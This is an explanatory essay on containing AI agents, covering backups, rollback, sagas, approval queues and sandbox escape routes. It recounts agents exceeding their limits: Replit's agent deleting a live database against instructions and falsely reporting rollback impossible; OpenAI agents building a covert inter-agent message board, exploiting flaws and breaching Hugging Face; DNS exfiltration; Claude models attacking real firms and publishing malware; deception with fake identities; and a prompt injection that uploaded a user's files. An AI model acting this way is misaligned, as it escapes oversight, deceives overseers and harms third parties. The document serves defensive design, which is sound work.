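An agent can delete a backup without a stolen token. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models routine tasks on nine kinds of database, usually with the broad access that a standard installation provides. The agents permanently destroyed protected data in 392 trials, and in 215 of those the only loss was a backup copy stored beside the original. Most of these agents had been told to tidy the database and remove anything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Others deleted it to free disk space. A user might not notice such a deletion until the original failed.

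Giving the agent a less powerful account helps, but the agent may find a way into a more powerful one. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts (0.6 per cent), agents used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table. Agents saw the password in only 106 trials, and used it in about 23 per cent of those. No password or token for the account that can delete the backups should therefore be stored anywhere the agent can read.

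*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on credentials that a thief could use to destroy the means of recovery too. For example, keeping backups in a separate cloud account adds little protection if the agent's computer is logged in to both accounts. Some storage services can block all deletions for a fixed period, which protects the backup even from its owner's account.

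Separate backups can work very well. Kaya and colleagues ran up to 21 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, on each of four database systems. Without preparation, 15 to 18 mistakes on each system caused permanent loss, but none did when the researchers had made the minimum backup described in that system's documentation. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no customer activity in between, so this was an easy test of recovery.

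Even there, the restored databases weren't always safe. One of the mistakes created a new administrator account. That account survived the restoration on MySQL and MariaDB because the backup covered the application's data but not the list of users. An attacker who had created such an account could have used it to get back in.

### What a rollback destroys

Suppose the agent installs a harmful package in its third action and then takes 30 more actions to fix the failing test. Returning to the state after the second action removes both the package and the fix.

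More frequent snapshots help only a little when a person notices a mistake an hour later. If the owner takes a snapshot every k actions and notices a mistake d actions after it occurs, a rollback discards on average about (k − 1)/2 good actions from before the mistake and d from after it. With k = 10 and d = 30, the average loss is 34.5 actions, and a snapshot after every action reduces it only to 30. Frequent snapshots help most when the agent checks its work immediately.

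The owner can save some of the work by listing the changes made since the clean snapshot, reviewing them and reapplying the good ones. This is fairly easy for source code, where each change is readable text, and much harder for a database in which customers have placed orders since the snapshot. If the database logs every change, the owner can replay the log up to the moment before the mistake, but any later orders still have to be handled separately.

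A rollback can also destroy evidence. The harmful file, the memory of the process that created it and any log inside the sandbox may disappear. The owner should therefore snapshot the damaged state before restoring anything, and examine it in a separate sandbox with no network access. This matters even more if the agent can start a rollback itself, as Planarian allows, because the agent could erase traces of what it did. Planarian keeps its notes on earlier attempts outside the restored state, so they survive, but they are only summaries and can't replace a full log.

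### Which snapshot is clean

A snapshot taken after the agent installed a harmful package also contains that package. To find the last clean snapshot, the owner needs a record of when the harm began, which may be long before the first visible symptom. For example, the log may show that tests started failing at action 20, even though the agent installed the package that broke them at action 3.

If the owner has a reliable test for the problem, such as searching for a particular file, they can quickly find the last snapshot taken before it appeared. As long as the problem remains in every later snapshot, the owner can test the middle snapshot, discard half the candidates and repeat. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 snapshots. But a snapshot that passes the test may still contain other problems, such as a second file that an attacker planted.

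Planarian gives each snapshot a description of its state and a list of what happened when the agent continued from it. An agent playing a Mario game used this information to choose where to restart, and scored 15 times as much as an agent without snapshots. Taking snapshots without ever going back to one also raised the score, though by less, possibly because it changed the game's timing. The descriptions can't establish that a snapshot is free of hidden code.

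*Safe to Resume?* warns that saving more of the system's state doesn't by itself make recovery safe. Before letting the agent continue, the owner should compare the restored files with a trusted copy, check the list of user accounts and issue new credentials.

The owner also has to keep snapshots for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem. Yan's sandbox deletes its copy as soon as a command succeeds, and DeltaBox deletes snapshots that the agent's search can no longer return to. Both policies save space, but if the package starts causing problems a month after the upgrade, neither system is likely to have a snapshot from before the upgrade.

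## What can be done about actions that cannot be undone?

Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange a training day for 30 people. The agent reserves a room at a conference centre, pays a £500 deposit, orders lunch from a caterer and emails the invitations. Then somebody notices that it chose the wrong month. Restoring the sandbox removes the agent's notes about the booking, but it does not return the deposit or recall the invitations because, as Yan observes, a file-system snapshot cannot "un-send" a web request.

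Restoring the sandbox can make matters worse by leading the agent to repeat an action. If the agent resumes the task from a snapshot taken before it paid for a booking, its files and memory contain no record of the payment, so it may pay again.

### Gray's classes of action

Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A database transaction either commits, so that all its changes take effect, or aborts, so that none do. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided actions into three classes according to what the system must do about them when a transaction aborts:

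| Class | If the transaction aborts | Example from the training day |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The system can ignore the action | Writing notes in a temporary file |
| Protected | The system can and must undo the action | Adding the event to the company's own calendar |
| Real | The system cannot undo the action | Sending the invitations |

Gray's examples of real actions, which cannot be undone, include dispensing cash and moving an aeroplane's wing. A system can carry out a protected action immediately, as long as it first logs the old value so that it can undo the action. It has to postpone a real action, keeping it on a list until the transaction commits. The listed actions are numbered, so if the system crashes while working through them and starts again, it can discard repeats.

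Dealings with other companies don't fit these three classes well. Gray discusses a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer who then cancels. To the airline, the flight booking was a complete transaction, so the travel agent can't abort it afterwards. The travel agent can only offset it with a second transaction, such as a cancellation, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Likewise, the company can ask for a refund of its deposit for the training day but can't delete the payment from the centre's accounts.

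### When output may leave

Researchers who study crash recovery call a related difficulty the output-commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer that can't take back a printed character and a cash machine that can't get back the money it has paid out. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later.

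Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini developed an influential method for this in 1985. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes machines that carry on working before they have saved the messages they receive, but hold back any output to the outside world. If D(o) is the set of messages that led to an output o, and L is the set of messages already saved in storage that survives a crash, the system releases o only when:

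D(o) ⊆ L

An agent's language model can answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose the agent compares two conference centres, pays a deposit to the first, and then the machine crashes. If the harness restores an older snapshot and queries the model again, the model may choose the second centre and pay another deposit. The harness can prevent this by saving the model's reply, along with the information it was based on, before sending the payment. After a crash, it reuses the saved reply. Saving a reply usually adds only milliseconds of delay.

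However, this rule assumes that the owner wants to restore the saved state. That is true after a crash, but an owner who discovers that the agent chose the wrong month wants to discard that choice. To guard against deliberate rollbacks as well, the harness would have to hold the payment until somebody had decided that the booking was right, which can take hours.

### Holding an action in a queue

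The simplest way to allow time for that decision is a queue outside the sandbox. When the agent calls its email tool, the harness stores the invitations and reports that they are waiting. If somebody notices the wrong month, the owner can delete the invitations before they are sent. Gmail's "undo send" works like this, delaying each message for up to 30 seconds.

Like an edit automaton, the queue can't hold back an action if the program needs an answer to it. The queue can hold the invitations, but it has to let the message to the centre through, because the agent needs the reply to know whether the room is available.

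*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats actions that can be undone differently from those that cannot. When an agent books a holiday, the system makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations, but it holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is settled. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

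In one test, Atomix held back all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. But this works only if the developer has labelled the email tool as irreversible. If a developer mislabels a tool as reversible, Atomix runs it immediately. Atomix also doesn't verify that a message is correct, although a developer can add a check that runs before release.

Holding an action can also confuse the agent. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen points out that an agent that believes it has sent an email may send a follow-up while the first email is still in the queue. The harness can tell the agent that the email is pending, but then the agent has to plan around an email that may never be sent. A held payment can go out of date too. If the centre's offer lasts 15 minutes and the review takes an hour, the harness needs to check the offer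 again before paying.

### Simulating the action

An owner can also have the agent rehearse a payment. Many payment companies provide a test mode that accepts fake card numbers and moves no money. A rehearsal would show the amount, recipient and date of the booking, so a reviewer could spot the wrong month before any money was spent. The reviewer still wouldn't know whether the real room was free or whether the bank would decline the real card.

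Some services offer a dry run, which checks a request against current data without carrying it out. This is more informative than a test mode, but if an agent is booking a room, another customer may still take it between the dry run and the booking.

A provisional booking avoids this problem. The centre might hold the room for 24 hours without charge, and a card authorisation can set aside the £500 without transferring it. The agent gets an answer from the actual service, and the owner can confirm or cancel. If the owner does nothing, the room hold and the card authorisation both lapse. Engineers call this pattern try-confirm-cancel, and Atomix borrows from it. It is probably the best of these remedies for the training day, but it works only where the other company offers it.

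### Asking at the point of commitment

Many harnesses require approval before each tool call, which leads to approval fatigue. The agent could instead do all the preparation and ask once, just before the first step that can't be reversed. For an event booking, the request would list the date, the price, the cancellation terms and the people invited. The approver is more likely to notice a wrong month in this one request than in a series of separate ones. The harness then has to send exactly what the person approved.

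Judging the whole job at once can also expose a problem that no single step reveals. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a system failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but the summary may reveal the key.

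The Cordon system makes local changes in a private copy and queues outgoing messages. It also records which earlier results each change or message was based on. At the end, it checks all the changes and messages together against the user's current wishes, the agent's permissions and the owner's policy, then either releases them all or discards them all. After a message is sent, Cordon can only keep the records needed to audit it or compensate for its effects.

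Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 jobs that each broke a policy when nothing intervened. Cordon stopped all 45 before any forbidden effect took place, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The result supports judging the whole job, but it doesn't establish how much better Cordon is than the tools people use, because the researchers tested their own imitations of those tools.

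### Making repeats harmless

Suppose the connection fails after the harness sends the deposit, leaving the owner unsure whether the payment went through. An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment, makes it safe to repeat the request:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key and saves it outside the sandbox.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service makes the payment and stores the key and the result in the same database transaction.
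4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without charging again.

The numbers in Gray's list of postponed actions served the same purpose. For an agent, the first step is the easiest to get wrong. If the harness stores the key inside the sandbox, restoring a snapshot can erase it. When the agent resumes, the harness creates a new key, and the service treats the request as a second payment. The same happens if the model labels a retry as a new payment. It is safer for the harness to tie the key to one step of the job, such as "deposit for the March training day", and reuse it every time the model proposes that step.

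These keys work only if the service supports them, and some services delete them after about a day and then treat a repeated request as new. If the agent has the wrong month, a key doesn't correct the error and only prevents the company from making the mistaken payment more than once.

### Compensating afterwards

If the deposit has gone out and the booking was wrong, the owner has to compensate. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this for long-running database transactions, which would block other users if they kept everything locked. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each smaller transaction commits immediately and has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on.

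The training day has four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the room | Cancel the reservation | Another customer has already gone elsewhere |
| 2 | Pay the £500 deposit | Request a refund | A cancellation fee |
| 3 | Order lunch | Cancel the order | A charge for food already bought |
| 4 | Email the invitations | Send a correction | 30 people have read the first email |

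If every step succeeds, the saga is T₁ T₂ T₃ T₄. If the caterer refuses the order in step 3, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, so the full sequence is:

T₁ T₂ C₂ C₁

The company asks for its deposit back and then cancels the room, undoing the steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the room first, the centre might no longer have an open booking to refund. The system also logs each completed step, so after a crash it can determine which compensations are still due.

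A compensation has to offset the original action rather than restore the old value. Suppose the company's account holds £2,000. The agent pays £500, a customer then pays in £300, and the balance is £1,800. Setting the balance back to £2,000 would wipe out the customer's payment, whereas a £500 refund gives the correct balance of £2,300. Gray noted that additions and subtractions can be safely undone this way even when other changes happen in between, but that nobody knew how far the method would generalise.

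A compensation can itself fail. If the centre's refund system is down, the harness can keep trying, with an idempotency key so that the centre doesn't refund the deposit twice. If the centre refuses the refund, retrying won't help and the saga can't return to the start. Without lunch, it may not be able to finish either. Gray's last resort was a compensating transaction that sends a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Atomix similarly marks the result as unresolved and reports it to the operator. A designer can reduce the risk by putting the steps with the worst compensations last, which is a good reason to send the invitations only after the centre and the caterer have both confirmed.

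Other people can also act on a saga's unfinished state, because each step is visible as soon as it commits. A colleague might read the invitation and buy a non-refundable train ticket. The payment for another company bill might bounce while the £500 is missing, and the bank might charge a fee. The saga's compensations cancel the room and recover the deposit, but they don't reverse either of these losses. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Atomix has this limit too. It can stop one of its own transactions from relying on another that hasn't settled, but it can't control what an outside company sees and does in the meantime.

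*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes that an agent's task should commit only if it meets its conditions, and that the system should otherwise roll back or compensate for the task's effects so that no invalid ones remain. The last column of the table suggests that compensation alone can't achieve this for most dealings with other people, so it has to be combined with holding actions back.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared several recovery methods on customer-service tasks for an online shop, injecting a fault into each tool call with a probability of 30 per cent. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover or duplicated effects, while compensation alone and five other methods finished at most two. But replaying the work from saved checkpoints finished 16, so the test gives no real evidence that Atomix recovers better than replay. Atomix's advantage over replay is that it holds back irreversible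 messages. The fault rate was also far higher than most services would have in practice.

These ideas are still rare in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. It calls SagaLLM (2025) the most principled response to external effects. SagaLLM attaches a compensation to each step of an agent's plan.

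### GoEx and STRATUS

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEx, an early attempt to build undo into an agent's tools. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than before. GoEx therefore let the agent act first and offered a way to reverse the action, such as undoing a database change or making a second call to a web service. When an action couldn't be reversed, GoEx relied on limiting the damage the action could do.

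For the training day, the company might give the agent a payment card with a total limit of £600 and let it email only company staff. The agent could still book the day for the wrong month, but it couldn't lose more than £600 on the card. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an agent limited only to £100 per payment could lose £5,000 in 50 payments. Damage from leaked information is harder to limit, because one email can reveal an entire customer list.

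STRATUS, a 2025 system from IBM Research and the University of Illinois, repairs faults in cloud services. According to miclchen, it groups the agent's changes into transactions and rolls back any transaction that doesn't improve the service. It also rejects any proposed action that is destructive and unrecoverable, such as deleting a database. The agent must then find a reversible alternative or ask a person.

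According to its developers, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. This suggests that strict rules about reversibility need not make an agent less capable, and may help it by letting it undo a failed repair and try another. But the earlier agents differed from STRATUS in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from rollback.

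Cloud repair also suits this design unusually well, because most repairs change settings that the agent can change back, and the system can measure whether a service is healthy. Invitations to the training day can't be taken back once sent, so STRATUS's rule would presumably reject them or refer them to a person. No automatic measurement would show that the agent had booked the wrong month.

### A deleted production database

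In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

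The data survived because Replit had kept an earlier version of the database. In Gray's terms, deleting data is a protected action if the system keeps the old version and a real action if it destroys the only copy. Railway's delay on deletions, introduced after the PocketOS case, similarly protects data even if nobody reviews the agent's request. The agent's false statement also gives owners a reason to check with the hosting service rather than the agent before giving up on lost data.

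The data was in danger because the agent was working directly on the live database, with only an instruction not to make changes. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that made the same mistake in a development database would destroy only test data.

### What waiting costs

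Holding back every external effect for approval removes much of the reason to use an agent. Someone who has to approve each booking and email might as well do the work themselves. For urgent jobs, such as repairing a failed service, an hour's wait for approval can do more harm than most of the agent's likely mistakes.

There is little good evidence on how much time review takes. miclchen estimates that a person could check 20 routine actions in two to five minutes, but this is a guess that assumes the reviewer mostly skims, and a reviewer who skims may miss an error such as a wrong month. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon shortened tasks by about 25 to 28 per cent, but they did not count the time spent waiting for approval, so their result does not show how much delay review adds.

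The delay depends less on the number of actions than on how often the agent has to stop for review. If it stops r times and each review takes w minutes, the total delay is about r × w minutes. For example, if a review takes 30 minutes and each of the training day's four steps must be reviewed before the next can begin, the reviews add two hours. If the agent can instead make a provisional booking, authorise the card without charging it, and draft the lunch order and invitations, one review at the end covers all four steps and adds only 30 minutes.

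The objection is convincing against a rule that holds every action, but much weaker against one that holds only actions whose effects the owner can neither reverse nor tolerate. The agent could immediately look up prices, make free provisional bookings, and spend small amounts up to a fixed total. Final payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would wait. Even lookups carry some risk, because a search query can reveal what the company is planning.

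miclchen also argues that the fair comparison is often with an agent that has no access at all. Many people won't let an agent send email on their behalf, because one bad message could cost more than the time it saves. They might allow it if every message went into a queue first, and the agent would then be more useful to them despite the delay. This seems right for office work like the training day. It doesn't help an agent that has to repair a service at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to review the queue. The owner of that agent could instead approve a short list of reversible repairs in advance, such as restarting a server, and let everything else wait until somebody wakes up.

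## How do effects get out of a sandbox?

An owner can hold back a payment or an email only if it passes through the queue. Effects can also leave by routes the owner never considered, even when the kernel, the proxy and the credential broker enforce every rule correctly. The pull-request job offers an example of each main route:

| Route | Example in the pull-request job |
|---|---|
| An approved destination offers more functions than the owner intended | The agent may contact GitHub to download a package, but GitHub also accepts uploads to strangers' accounts |
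| Separate sandboxes share a service | Two agents leave messages for each other in a package store |
| The filter doesn't cover a channel | The proxy checks web requests, but name lookups take a different path |
| Trusted software outside runs a file from the sandbox | The developer's editor runs a task that the agent wrote into the project |
| Text influences another agent or a person | An agent that reviews pull requests follows an instruction in the description |

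None of these requires a kernel flaw or a covert channel, and the owner didn't intend any of them, unlike paying the deposit for the training day.

### An approved destination with too many functions

In one case, hidden instructions gave Claude Cowork a key to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, and Claude used it to upload a user's files there. The proxy allowed the upload because the service was on its approved list. Anthropic observes that the data left even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

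Approving a domain also approves every function the agent can reach there, so Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list of approved domains as a grant of capabilities. It previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a second proxy that inspects traffic to its own service. It passes a request only if the request carries the token that Cowork's virtual machine received for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make the service fetch data from elsewhere. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy, so the fix protects better against hidden instructions than against a full takeover of the machine.

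Most agents need to reach a model, and some model services can search the web or fetch pages themselves. A sandbox that allows connections only to the model's address may still give the agent indirect access to much of the web. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends treating the model's address as a possible exit like any other. CoSAI (2026) reports tests in which agents used the model's address to get around a restricted proxy.

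### A service that separate sandboxes share

OpenAI trains and tests its research models in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. In early 2026, agents in these sandboxes got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download the packages. Many sandboxes used the same credentials for it, so their agents could all leave files in one place, on a machine with network access that they lacked.

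On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), notes like this grew into a message board. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents didn't at first need a vulnerability to use the board, because their shared credentials already let them write files. They did need one to reach the internet, and by 26 May they were exploiting a flaw that made Artifactory send requests for them. Blocking the sandbox's own connections couldn't prevent this, because the connections came from Artifactory.

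The most serious consequences came in July, during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents searched online for answers and reasoned that Hugging Face might host some. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

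METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not learn how significant this was |
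| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

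The repair on 5 July cleared the message board but did not fix what had caused the trouble. Separate sandboxes still shared a service, and that service could still reach the internet. On 8 July agents built a new board using a different Artifactory feature, and they soon found other flaws that let them reach the internet.

According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems and six days before OpenAI's alert. But the agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

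The agents had also probed Hugging Face earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that they had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. There is no evidence that this attempt led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers said the probing went beyond what its report described.

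OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. An alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did on 27 June, when they knew about the message board and let the evaluation continue.

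A blocked request can be a warning. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet, and the agent then got out through Artifactory. CoSAI recommends raising an alert when a sandbox blocks a connection, and comparing these alerts across runs. An alert on that block would have come two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

### A channel the filter did not cover

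In September, OpenAI's research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates server names into network addresses (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). A filter that checks only web connections doesn't examine DNS lookups.

OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after this incident. The gap existed even though the company had already spent two months strengthening its sandboxes.

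Starting with no channels and adding the necessary ones is safer than starting with a working network and blocking the dangerous ones, because the second approach requires the owner to think of every channel in advance. Ghosh's virtual machine takes the first approach. It has no network card, so a name lookup can't leave the machine unless host software provides a route.

### Files that run later

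A sandbox usually lets an agent write anywhere in the project folder. Editors, version-control tools and other agents outside the sandbox may later run commands from files there. NVIDIA's ban on changes to configuration files is meant to prevent this, but someone has to know which files count as configuration files.

According to Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, checks can miss effects because they usually approve a name, such as a file path, while the effect depends on what the name refers to when another program uses it. A path can be a link to a file somewhere else. Some tools also recognise a special folder by the files inside it, so a rule that protects the folder's usual name misses a copy under another name. Commey cites a series of seven disclosed escapes from coding agents' sandboxes, most of which only left a file for an outside tool to run, without breaking the sandbox.

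Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, gives the agent no direct access to file contents, the network or other programs. The agent sends each request to a broker, which identifies the actual file, program or server before it applies the owner's policy. The broker then checks that it is using the same object it approved. If a person has to approve the request, the approval covers only that object, expires after ten minutes and works once. Programs that the broker starts run in a sandbox with the same or stricter file rules.

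Commey tested this with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. Eight of them planted a file for a tool outside the sandbox. Ten of the 74 reproduced incidents disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The comparison systems were a list of permitted tools and commands, and the same list combined with a sandbox for commands, similar to those in current coding agents:

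| Attacks | Succeeded against the list | Succeeded against the list and sandbox | Result with Commey's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 succeeded, 14 held for review, 58 blocked |
| 8 planted files | 8 | 8 | 5 held for review, 3 blocked |
| 10 replayed incidents | 10 | 6 | 3 held for review, 7 blocked |

The ordinary sandbox stopped none of the planted files because it allowed writing to the project. It was much better at stopping harmful programs running inside it from writing outside the project or opening a connection. The total of 56 makes the sandbox look somewhat worse than it is, partly because the comparison system had no approval step, so all six attacks on approvals counted as successes.

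The two attacks that beat Commey's design disguised a secret and sent it to an approved destination. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but it can't detect every disguise. The safety of the 14 held requests also depends on the reviewer, and Commey excludes cases where a misleading description persuades the reviewer.

All the attacks came from the designer's own test suite, so outsiders may find others. Commey found eight flaws in the prototype while building the tests and reviewing the code. In one, the agent could get a reviewer's approval for a harmless set of changes, then add a harmful file before using the approval. The fix cancels the approval if the pending changes differ from those the reviewer saw.

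The design completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval requests, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. It probably couldn't do the pull-request job without changes, because package installers commonly use the network and start other programs, and programs in its sandbox can't do either. The prototype runs only on macOS.

Ordinary source code remains a problem for any design of this kind. Commey's default rules let the agent edit source code, since that is its job, and the developer will eventually run that code outside the sandbox. The rules can protect an editor's settings from the agent, but they can't show that a new line in the program is harmless.

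### Text that reaches another agent or a person

Text can also have effects outside the sandbox if an agent or a person acts on it. Anthropic expects this to become a larger problem as agents keep more material between sessions, including memories and standing instructions. An injected instruction that gets into this material is loaded again every time the agent starts. If the material is stored outside the sandbox, deleting the sandbox doesn't remove the instruction.

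Dividing work between agents can keep the text of an untrusted web page away from the main agent, if a second agent reads the page and reports only the facts. But if the main agent trusts that report more than it would trust the page, it is more likely to follow an instruction that ends up in the report.

Anthropic came close to an accident like this after its February exercise with stolen credentials. Staff shared the harmful instructions on the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss them. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so staff added a unique marker to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked it up.

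During the Hugging Face attack, messages between agents changed the agents' behaviour. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't run code on real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

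An agent can also affect things outside its sandbox by deceiving people. CoSAI describes a July test by AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created two fake identities, submitted a malicious pull request to a real open-source project and tried to deceive people with targeted messages. Such an attack depends on persuading a maintainer to accept the pull request. A sandbox that allows pull requests can't check whether their descriptions are honest.

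### Misconfigured sandboxes and defective software

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found that Claude models had attacked three real organisations in six of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them with access. One company became a target because its name matched a fictional company's in the test.

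In another of these cases, Claude published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners had it removed about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware.

Anthropic intended these environments to have a network boundary, but they were misconfigured and had none. A simple test before a run can reveal that the internet is reachable. In the July breach at OpenAI, by contrast, Artifactory was doing the job OpenAI had installed it for, but it contained flaws that even its maker didn't know about, and no routine check reveals flaws of that kind.

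| Incident | Boundary that failed | Detection and response | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The package service, through unknown software flaws | An alert 8 days after agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, with the first shutdowns soon after | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user of another online service |
| OpenAI, September | The network filter, which didn't cover name lookups | Detected by a monitor, and stopped by staff about two and a half hours later | The operator of an outside chatbot |
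| Anthropic, from April | The intended network boundary, which was missing | About three months for the earliest case | Three organisations, and the owners of the 15 systems |

The September case seems closer to a misconfiguration than a software defect, because the filter's coverage was incomplete. The Modal customer also had a configuration problem. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own isolation had held.

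According to CoSAI, the organisations that Claude attacked hadn't noticed either. Reading a sample of the logs by hand would probably have missed the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six bad runs among 141,006. Anthropic concluded that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

In an earlier Anthropic test, a simulated user told Claude Mythos Preview to escape its container and send a message. The model got past a restriction that should have limited it to a few services, and the researcher found out when the model's email arrived. The model had also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. CoSAI notes that the model didn't reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

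Meta and Google have also had incidents, though fewer details are public. Meta has said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It isn't clear from that statement alone whether a boundary was missing or defective, how quickly Meta responded, or who was affected. Green writes that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into mild attacks on some websites. If Google prompted the attacks, the main failure may have been what it asked the model to do.

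### Is proper configuration enough?

Some security specialists attribute the Hugging Face breach more to the sandbox than to the models' abilities. In TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder argues that many sandboxes are poorly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that even a freely available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with the right tools.

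Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that sandboxing is sufficient. He notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store that changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants are also separate, but they share email, chat and documents, which Green says gives them "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and here it would be text that persuades each agent to send it to others. OpenAI researchers have found that models will spread such text, though Green says nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

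Anthropic's evaluation incidents are a good reason to configure sandboxes properly. CoSAI recommends a test before every run to confirm that the sandbox blocks what it should, and such a test would have found the open connection.

The July breach only partly supports this. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credentials, and Green notes that it hadn't patched a flaw in Artifactory's Linux kernel that had been known for weeks. Both were avoidable. But no setting would have removed unknown flaws from Artifactory. A different design could have made those flaws much less useful. One example is a store that holds packages copied in advance, has no internet access and doesn't let agents write to it, though agents then can't get a package nobody has copied. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and, at first, blocked all their outgoing traffic.

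It can also be hard to tell what counts as "proper". Cowork's approved list was configured as Anthropic intended, but Anthropic misunderstood what an entry meant. Using a standard product doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a warning from the security company Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine has too many exploitable features to contain a model skilled at hacking.

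Green's argument is weakest for the package store he begins with, because giving each sandbox its own store, or a shared one that agents can't write to, would have prevented that message board. The argument is much stronger for email, because an email assistant has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its owner can't close the channel without giving up the assistant. The owner can still configure limits on whom it writes to, which could matter a lot.

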